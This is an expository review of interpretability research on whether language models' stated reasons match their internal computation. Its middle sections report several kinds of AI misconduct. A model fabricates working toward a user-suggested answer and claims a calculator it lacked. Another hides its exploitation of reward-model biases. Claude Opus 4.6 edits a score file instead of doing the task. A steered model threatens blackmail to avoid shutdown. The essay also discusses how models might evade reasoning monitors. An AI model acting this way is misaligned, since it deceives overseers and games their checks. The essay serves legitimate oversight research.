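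The researchers settled their labels and groupings before they measured these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit. Some of the agreement is still automatic, because the technique holds the activity of earlier layers at fixed values, and within those layers the direct effects have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

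### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly, and its attribution graph shows two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum. Its features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes only the last digit. Its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

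When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers also computed the graph for this conversation and found the same two paths, so the question hadn't prompted the model to switch to the method taught in schools.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while gradient descent separately shaped the circuits that add. Nothing in training required the explanations to match the circuits. Similarly, the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment gave plausible reasons for a choice that had other causes.

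The model's reply is an excellent justification because it is easy to follow and lets readers confirm that the answer is 95. But it is a poor guide to the learned process, and someone who relied on it could wrongly predict where the model will fail. They would expect mistakes mainly in sums that require carrying a 1. A model that combines a rough estimate with a last digit could also get 32 + 53 wrong by ten if its estimate were too far off, even though that sum requires no carrying.

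The same circuits operate in text that doesn't mention arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the year of publication, 1995. The model predicts this year partly with the feature for 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

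In the addition example, the model explained its answer afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues also examined reasoning that the model wrote before answering. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it computed the square root of 64, as its written steps indicated.

They then gave the model a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one version, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model seems to have guessed, though the method might have missed something.

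In another version, the user said in the prompt that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it presented as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4 or for division by 5 moved its output away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model produced working that led to those answers. With the square root, it second-guessed itself a little but always arrived at the correct answer.

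This is an example of a justification that could persuade people while a different computation produces the answer. If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 would look right to someone making a rough check. The next step, 0.8 × 5 = 4, is correct. An overseer who checked the solution line by line would probably accept it.

Changing the suggested answer, as in a hint test, is enough to show that the answer influences the model. The graph also shows how it does so, including the division that the written steps reverse. It doesn't explain why the model used the suggestion, because that depends on attention patterns. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find, whereas someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not.

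Some explanations the model gave after answering do match its computation. In one prompt, a woman 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and the model has to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, then explained that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active before the word had appeared. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, which fits another diagnosis it had represented.

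In a similar case, the model suggested asking a man with signs of heart trouble about chest pain, and explained that the answer would significantly change how to approach the diagnosis. This is good medical reasoning, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each possible diagnosis.

A harder test is a model that has learned not to mention its reasons. In earlier work that Lindsey and colleagues build on, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and penalised it for referring to those biases. A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one of 100 when they presented the same messages outside a conversation. One supposed bias favours poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features reduced the model's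 probability of adding such a verse from about 48 to about 12 per cent. So the model still used the biases, even though the penalty had stopped it from mentioning them. Here too, though, the researchers knew what they were looking for.

### Representations that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that produces readable words without requiring people to label a graph by hand for each prompt. According to Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), they looked for internal patterns that enable a model to output something, whether or not it does.

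Their tool is the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word at some later point. Wang and colleagues, whose detector of unfaithful reasoning uses the same lens, give its central calculation for a layer l:

J(l) = E[ Σ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t) ], summed over every position t′ from t onwards.

Here h(l, t) is the model's internal state at layer l and position t in the text, and L is the last layer. Each term measures how much a small change in that state would alter the last layer's state at the same position or a later one. E is the average over many ordinary texts. The researchers multiply a state by J(l), then apply the model's usual final step for turning states into words, which produces a ranked list of the words that the state tends to make the model say. They call the collection of patterns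 behind these words the J-space.

A word on this list could reflect a decision that the model makes elsewhere without affecting that decision. The researchers tested this by editing the patterns. They asked Claude to think of a sport, saw "soccer" in the J-space, and replaced it with an equally strong pattern for "rugby". Claude then answered that it had been thinking of rugby. When they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared internally, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in four prompts made Claude give China's capital, language, continent and currency, so four different computations must have used the same representation.

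The researchers also removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently, and it classified sentiment and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

These patterns matter, but most of the model's processing happens outside them. The J-space contains a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the internal activity. In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's J-space while it read a Spanish passage. Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so its report about the language and its ability to write it had come from different parts of the computation.

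The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, discuss another example of what lies outside the J-space. Language models track how many characters a line contains, because this helps predict where the line will break. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out that this count normally stays out of the J-space but enters it when a task explicitly requires it. They compare this with people, who can mostly introspect only on slow, step-by-step thinking. They suggest that Claude's false account of its addition reflects the same kind of limit, but say the evidence for this is not yet sufficient.

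Their suggestion would explain why the model described the school method. If it can't put the two paths for 36 + 59 into words, it has to answer from what it knows about addition in general. But even a computation that shows up in the J-space may be only partly reportable. When Claude silently worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven", which are the results of the two steps but don't show how the network squares 3.

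Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and got the same results. In his part of the external commentary, he accepts that models have some such space for intermediate results. He is less sure about the finer claims, some of which may have other explanations or may not hold for other models. He expects the lens to be useful in practice, such as for suggesting hypotheses about a model's odd behaviour, but limited. One known limit is that it can find only concepts that correspond to a single token.

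Anthropic has used the lens to look for misconduct. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. "Manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it typed the false values. That single word is informative, but it isn't enough to tell whether the network was planning to deceive or had recognised its action as manipulation.

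The researchers have better evidence from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space as it read the scenario. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on representing the situation as a test, whatever explanation the model might have given.

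They also tried to change the J-space by training a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions, not on the task itself. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in their evaluations, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space while it worked. This is some evidence that rewarding good reasons can shape the processes behind them. But because developers can put "honest" into the J-space by training, the word may be weaker evidence that the model is being honest after such training.

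### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from activations

An overseer can't check thousands of chains of thought by hand. Wang and colleagues built a detector that uses the Jacobian lens to classify whole chains as faithful or unfaithful.

They start with questions for which they have both a faithful and an unfaithful chain. They feed both chains to an open model and record its internal states in each layer at the ends of sentences and clauses, dividing each chain into five stages from beginning to end. For each layer and stage, they calculate the average difference between the states for faithful and unfaithful chains, then use the lens to find the words closest to that difference. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" go with faithful chains. For a new chain, the detector measures which of these words are active, where in the network they are active, and how this changes from stage to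 stage. A simple statistical model then uses these measurements to classify the chain as faithful or unfaithful.

The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. This is sensible because the data are uneven. In the largest of their five datasets, 889 of 1,016 chains are unfaithful, so a detector that called every chain unfaithful would be right 87.5 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50 per cent.

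The detector averaged 74.9 per cent across the five datasets with one open model and 73.7 per cent with another. The best alternatives scored 65.5 and 64.4 per cent. Two small language models that judged only the text averaged about 58 and 50 per cent, though a stronger judge might do much better. The detector's scores ranged from 85 and 88 per cent on the largest dataset to 64 and 62 per cent on biomedical questions.

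A high score means that the detector agrees with the labels, which came from a rule about disclosure in the largest dataset and from expert annotators in the other four. Every chain in the largest dataset ends in an answer that a misleading hint had suggested. The label is "faithful" if the chain acknowledges relying on the hint, and "unfaithful" if it omits the hint or invents another source. The annotators labelled chains from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose internal activity is not open to outside researchers. Nobody had compared the labels with a trace of the computation that produced each answer.

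A more basic difficulty is that the detector usually reads the activations of a small open model processing the question and finished chain, not those of the model that wrote the chain. Because the text determines those activations, the detector can pick up only information present in the text, though perhaps including cues that a human reader would miss. If one model reached its answer honestly and another worked backwards but wrote the same words, the detector would classify both the same way.

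The detector can still be useful, since many unfaithful chains may have recognisable signs. Wang and colleagues found that words linked to faithful chains were more often about the question's context and, later on, about checking, while words linked to unfaithful chains were more often about explaining and reporting. The detector also kept 88 to 90 per cent of its accuracy when they applied it unchanged to a different dataset. But a model that learned to write in the style of faithful reasoning might evade it. Detectors that read the activations of the model that wrote the chain, such as the one that predicted the use of a hint before the model had written anything, are more likely to catch this.

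### Teaching a model to describe its own computation

If models don't explain themselves accurately by default, developers could train them to do so, but correct explanations to train on are hard to find. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took these explanations from interpretability tools and experiments.

They trained explainer models to answer three kinds of question about a fixed target model: what kind of input activates a given internal feature, how the output changes if part of the internal state changes, and how it changes if part of the prompt is removed. For the third kind, they used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B". They ran the target with and without the hint, recorded whether its answer changed and to what, and trained the explainer to predict the result. The explainer thus learns from correct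 examples to report the hint's influence, which chains of thought often leave out.

The researchers wanted to know whether a model has privileged access to its own computation, which would let it learn to explain itself better than another model could. The table gives the share of exactly correct predictions about Qwen3-8B.

| Model that makes the prediction | Change to the internal state | Removal of the hint |
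|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, but the answer changed in about half. It defaulted to the plausible prediction that the hint didn't matter, and training largely corrected this.

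The advantage over Llama shows that the trained Qwen does more than guess what models in general would do. But it may not be observing its own computation. It could predict how the target would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and working out its own answer. Because it started as a copy of the target, it would tend to reach the same answer, while Llama has different knowledge and would make different mistakes. Similarly, a person who imagines a situation can predict their own choice better than a stranger could, without necessarily knowing why they would choose that way.

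The results for internal features support the same conclusion. The researchers passed a feature of Llama-3.1-8B directly into the explainer and had it describe the feature. Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 for similarity to existing labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 on them. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 with a randomly initialised translation between the two models' internal states, and 74.1 when the researchers had first trained the translation to align them. So having similar representations seems to matter more than being the same model.

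These explainers also reproduce the faults of the labels they were trained on. The existing labels for Llama's features predicted feature activity with a correlation of only 0.43, and the model's own descriptions did about as well, at 0.45. A description can therefore match its label and still miss much of what the feature responds to. Li and colleagues say that people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. They also warn that a model that understands itself better might be better at deception.

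Introspection experiments test what a model can report without this kind of training. Li and colleagues describe an unsettled debate about whether models that predict their own behaviour well have privileged access or have learned patterns that an outsider could also learn. One way to test this is to plant something inside the network, because the experimenter then knows the right answer and the prompt doesn't contain it. Anthropic told Claude that someone might have injected a thought into its processing, and added the pattern for "lightning" while Claude read the question. Claude reported that the thought was about lightning, and the method worked for many other concepts.

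A plausible guess from the prompt can't account for the answer here, but the Jacobian lens selects patterns because they make the model more likely to say a particular word. Adding the pattern for "lightning" should therefore make "lightning" a likely answer even if the model can't detect anything unusual. To show that it did, researchers would need to know how often it reports an injected thought when there is none, and whether it can distinguish an injected concept from one it has just read about. Even a model that passed both tests would have reported only a concept in its processing. To explain how it adds, it would have to report a procedure.

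### What would confirm an explanation

An experiment can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same result. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9 changed the model's output from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the feature affects the last digit. But 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both leave a 1 to carry, so a model that used the school method would have made the same change.

Suppose researchers replaced that feature in 36 + 59 with one for numbers ending in 1 and 2. If the model adds by carrying, the answer should become 83, because 1 + 2 leaves nothing to carry. If it combines an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 3, the answer should become 93. An explanation that correctly predicts the result in advance, when its rival predicts a different one, has much stronger support than one that only fits what people already know. The researchers have to run the experiment on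 the original model, since a replacement model might behave as predicted when the original doesn't.

The evidence must also come from a different source than the explanation. If a model learns to explain its features from one tool's labels, its agreement with that tool is not independent evidence. The same is true of a detector that agrees with labels based on the text. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods could easily have disagreed. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line in "habit" instead. Anthropic later used the Jacobian lens, which doesn't rely on trained features, to find planned rhymes, and replacing the planned word again changed the whole line. Both results came from the same company, so Nanda's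 replication of the lens's core findings on another developer's model is valuable.

An overseer can then test a model's explanation as a hypothesis. They could ask which facts the answer depended on, have someone else change the network's representation of those facts, and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. They would also need to test supposedly irrelevant facts in the same way, because a justification can include a real cause but omit a more important one. In principle, this could even distinguish an honest reporter from one that predicts what people would believe, if researchers could alter the network's representation of the diamond without altering the footage. They would first have to find that representation, and attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

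## How much of a trained network can be explained

Lindsey and colleagues found that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure doesn't measure how much of the computation they could explain on those prompts, and they warn that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An overseer checking a justification against the computation needs to know how much is unexplained and whether the real reason could be in that part.

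### What the features leave out

When Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*, they measured in several ways how closely the replacement model matched the original. In one test on a small 18-layer model, they ran the replacement without the usual corrections, and it predicted the same next word as the original on 50 per cent of the prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original was very confident, so the figure for ordinary text is probably higher.

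The features reproduced the neurons' output with a normalised error of about 11.5 per cent for the small model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the replacement model built for Haiku had three times as many features.

In one representative graph for the small model, 61 per cent of the influence on the answer came from the words of the prompt through features, and the rest came from the corrections.

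Making a graph readable loses still more, because a graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows. The table shows the effect of removing the least important nodes from a graph of how the small model completes an acronym. Completeness is the share of the important inputs to the graph's nodes that the remaining features account for.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
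| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person could understand 27 nodes quite well, but with so few nodes the graph omits a large part of what determined the answer.

A graph that is easier to read can be less accurate. When the small model had to complete "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", one type of replacement model showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The type that Ameisen and colleagues prefer merges such repeated features into one, which shortens the paths considerably. If the original model works by repeated reinforcement, the shorter graph misdescribes it.

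Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains some dangerous mechanism, and that an inspection would find such a mechanism a quarter of the time. If the inspection finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 7.7 per cent. If the inspection could find such a mechanism 95 per cent of the time, the probability would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

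Incomplete methods are much more useful for refuting justifications than for confirming them. The graph showing that Claude divided the suggested answer by 5 was enough to discredit its claim to have calculated a cosine, regardless of how much of the model remained unexplained.

### Rival explanations of one small network

If several explanations fit the same network equally well, explaining more of the network wouldn't show which one is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations.

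Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation has to state which logical steps the network takes and which neurons carry them out. The network might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it might check whether the first is 1 without the second, then the reverse. The researchers counted 56 formulas of this kind that a network of that depth could in principle implement.

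The researchers first removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 smaller circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every consistent way to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found 45,543 readings in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

A network built by hand shows how the same set of numbers can be interpreted in two ways. The network takes two inputs, a and b. The first neuron computes a + b and the second computes 2 − a − b. The next layer subtracts 1 from each value and replaces negative results with 0. The output is 1 minus the sum of the two results.

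| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Next layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 2 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| One on | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Both on | 2 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

Suppose an interpreter counts a neuron as active if its value is above 0.5. The first neuron means "at least one input is on" and the second "at least one input is off", and the output is 1 when both statements are true. With a threshold of 1.5, the first means "both are on" and the second "both are off", and the output is 1 when neither is true. Both accounts give the correct output for every input, but each neuron has a different meaning in each account.

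From the table, the first neuron seems to count the inputs that are on. Méloux and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no features, which rules out a count, so some of the ambiguity they found comes from that restriction. They also treat two circuits as competing explanations if both run the same algorithm in slightly different parts of the network. The total of 45,543 therefore shouldn't be taken too literally.

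Their other search is harder to dismiss because it used interventions, much like the replacement of Texas with California. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied the activity of those neurons from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm, so the interventions couldn't distinguish between the two.

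As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network they trained had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Language models do many things at once, so they may have fewer rival explanations than their size suggests, but nobody can list a language model's candidate explanations to check.

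How much uniqueness matters is also debatable. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results, and they don't have to choose between them. Similarly, every account of the XOR network gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. But an overseer of a large system can test only a tiny share of its possible inputs, so two explanations that agree on all the tests may disagree on the others. An honest reporter and one that simulates a human viewer can differ in this way. In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either.

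### When the translation does the work

Explaining a network requires translating between its numbers and steps a person can name, but a sufficiently powerful translation can supply those steps itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined causal abstraction, the formal theory behind the swapping experiments. Under this theory, an algorithm explains a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as changing the corresponding parts of the network.

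They prove that if nothing limits the translation, any algorithm for a task explains any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
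- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If a layer still contains everything about the input, an unlimited translator can calculate any variable from it, whether or not the network does. The translator can then pick a state of the layer that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then picks a name. With a flexible neural network as the translator, they matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. A linear translator, which can only rotate or reflect the model's internal state, came close to a perfect match only when the model was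 fully trained.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In a simpler task, one of the three algorithms matched only about half the time, even with the flexible translator. The researchers think this translator wasn't powerful enough.

Most interpretability research avoids the theorem by allowing only linear translations. But growing evidence suggests that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, and a linear method could miss these. Nobody has a principled rule for how complex a translation can be. Christiano's definition of universality has the same gap in its notion of a reasonable interpreter. In the experiments, simpler translators began to work as training progressed, so the complexity an explanation needs may be better evidence than how well it fits.

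### Experiments that mislead

Even a linear intervention can produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion.

For example, suppose a network stores a number x in neurons A and B, while neuron C is always 0 in normal use. The output is A + 2C, so it normally comes from A alone. An experimenter suspects that the sum B + C carries x to the output. On a run where x is 3, the experimenter changes this sum to 7, its value on another run, by adding 2 to both B and C. C is now 2, so the output is 3 + 4 = 7, as if x had been 7. The result seems to confirm the suspicion, but the experiment has only activated a pathway through C that the network never used.

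Makelov and colleagues discuss what further evidence would show that an intervention had found the real pathway, and they don't conclude that such experiments are worthless. Researchers who defended the method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control what a model does. That may be enough for someone trying to change a model's behaviour, but not for an overseer who wants to know whether the model's stated reason was its actual reason. In the example, B + C controls the output perfectly but has nothing to do with how the network normally produces it.

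Many explanations of AI decisions score each input by how much it contributed, without describing the model's internal steps. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, shows how little such scores can guarantee when the scoring method is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for a baseline. It is linear if it scores each input separately whenever the model only adds up separate contributions from its inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both properties.

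Suppose a lending model adds up contributions from income, debts and so on. The baseline income of £30,000 contributes 0.1, and the applicant's income of £40,000 contributes 0.3, so any complete and linear method must give income a score of 0.2. That score would be the same whether the contribution kept rising above £40,000 or fell sharply. An applicant who learns that income counted in their favour therefore can't tell whether earning slightly more would help.

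Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models flexible enough to have such shapes, nobody can conclude from these scores alone that a user will do better than guessing at predicting how the model responds to changes. Strong assumptions about the training algorithm or the data could restore some confidence. The theorems concern scores for a model's inputs, so they don't directly cover attribution graphs or experiments that change a model's internal activity.

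Retraining a model may change which inputs it relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as salary and monthly bank deposits. Two equally accurate models might rely mainly on different ones. A faithful ranking of the inputs has to differ between these models, while a stable ranking has to stay the same, so no ranking that orders every pair of inputs can be both faithful and stable. Ranking such inputs as tied would avoid the contradiction. Otherwise, an overseer may have to relearn which inputs matter after each update, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

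### What a short explanation can guarantee

One way to test whether an explanation covers enough of a network is to try to use it to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. On average, they were right for 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences.

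The explanation of these networks is easy to remember. They give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. With the sequence 5, 12, 40, 39, a network therefore gives 40 about 3.4 times as much attention as 39, and almost none to 5 and 12.

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million sequences. This requires no understanding of the network, but it soon becomes impossible as sequences get longer, since there are more than a billion billion sequences of ten numbers. A shorter proof has to use facts about how the network works. For instance, Gross and colleagues show that if a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four, so they need to check only the simpler ones.

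The shortest proofs also replace parts of the network with simple approximations, such as treating attention as depending only on a number's size. The proof then has to assume the worst case for whatever the approximation misses.

| Proof | Approximate calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
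| Use the full explanation of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but shorter arguments guarantee less of that accuracy. Without an algebraic trick for combining the different parts of the network, the last figure falls to 34.9 per cent.

Much of the loss comes from small errors with no pattern. If 100 errors of size 1 are equally likely to be positive or negative, they usually add up to around 10, because most of them cancel. Someone who doesn't know why they cancel has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues found that in their networks the worst case could be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

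This gives a fairly precise meaning to the idea of compressing a learned process into something a person can hold in mind. The sentence about attention and copying is correct, and it helps produce a proof that takes tens of millions of times less computation than checking every sequence. But the network's reliability also depends on thousands of small numbers that the sentence leaves out. A developer could assume that the errors from these numbers cancel, as such errors usually do, and Gross and colleagues suggest looking for weaker guarantees like this. That seems reasonable for real noise, but it would be risky if something harmful could have ended up hidden during training in the part that looks like noise.

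The method can also help grade explanations. Among proofs of the same type, the researchers got better guarantees for the networks that their simple description fitted more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can use compact proofs to assess mechanistic explanations obtained by any other method. So far, however, the networks are tiny, and the proofs need a precise definition of success, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but not for giving an honest reason.

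### Teaching grandmasters what a network learned

People can learn something from a network without being able to explain most of it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without human games and plays better than any person. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns that lead to a sequence of moves. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI system could learn it from examples.

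The researchers then worked with four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700. Each player solved puzzles that illustrated three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
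| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back to that square. The pawn move weakened the opposing king's defence, which let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen several moves later. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained why it worked. The grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles for this concept, but found two in four new ones.

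The percentages make the gains look more precise than they are. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles before the lesson and the same number after it, so the improvements amount to five, three, two and one extra correct answers. No comparison group did the second set without the lesson, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. One player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson on one concept but missed it in a later puzzle. But the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

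Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people know, but that people could learn it. Their results support this for the concepts they tested, but they had already discarded concepts that another AI couldn't learn, so the results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The players learned from examples of good moves and supplied the reasons themselves. The results make Kulveit's claim that explicable play is weak somewhat less convincing, because people may learn through study to justify a move that nobody could justify before. But learning to justify a move doesn't enable anyone to follow the computation that found it.

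### Full understanding or answers to specific questions

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, a change it describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now prefers to pick a measurable task that stands in for a safety goal and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its chain of thought, or adding a pattern to its internal activity (steering). It favors developing more complex methods only if these fail.

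In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours that year, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

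Lindsey and colleagues make the best case for keeping some of the ambition to explain trained networks. Researchers can often test an idea about how a model works with simple tools, but they have to think of the idea first, which will get harder as models become more capable. Attribution graphs let researchers notice mechanisms they weren't looking for. When a graph works, the main mechanism is usually clear within one or two hours, though confirming it can take longer. Lindsey and colleagues regard simpler methods as complementary to the graphs.

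Other critics object to judging research by near-term results. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories in advance. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of today's projects resembles theirs. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that never look inside the model, researchers will drop work that improves understanding but not the score. The post also criticises tools that turn a model's activity into sentences, because nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a sentence and the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. An overseer using such a tool would have to check its output as well as the model's own justification.

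Advocates of the pragmatic approach are probably right about what researchers can deliver soon. The approach is less suited to checking whether a written justification is faithful, because one of its recommended first steps is to read the chain of thought, which is what the overseer is trying to verify. How much understanding an overseer needs also depends on the question. An overseer who wants to know whether nationality influenced a loan decision can look for that one factor and ignore most of the network. Ruling out every improper influence would require much better coverage of the network than anyone has achieved, or a list of possible improper influences that the overseer could trust to be complete.

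## What developers report about reasoning in deployed models

The companies that make the most capable AI systems already monitor their models' reasoning, though they can't fully explain how the networks work. While a model works on a task, a second model, called a monitor, reads its chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. Most published figures on how well this works come from the companies themselves, mainly OpenAI.

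In July 2025, 41 researchers from rival developers, universities and safety organisations published a joint position paper on this practice. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) described readable reasoning as a new but "fragile" opportunity for AI safety. A model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, which is the argument METR tested with its difficult clues. Or it may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, and it could lose that tendency in training without losing any ability. A monitor that finds nothing wrong in reasoning the model didn't need to write therefore provides only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

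Korbak and colleagues listed several ways developers could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning. Training on results alone rewards whatever text leads to right answers, and enough of this training could make the text drift away from ordinary English. Grading the reasoning directly could make it look better but reveal less. Training the final answer to please people can also change the reasoning, because the same weights may produce both. New architectures could let a model reason at length in its internal activity without writing anything down.

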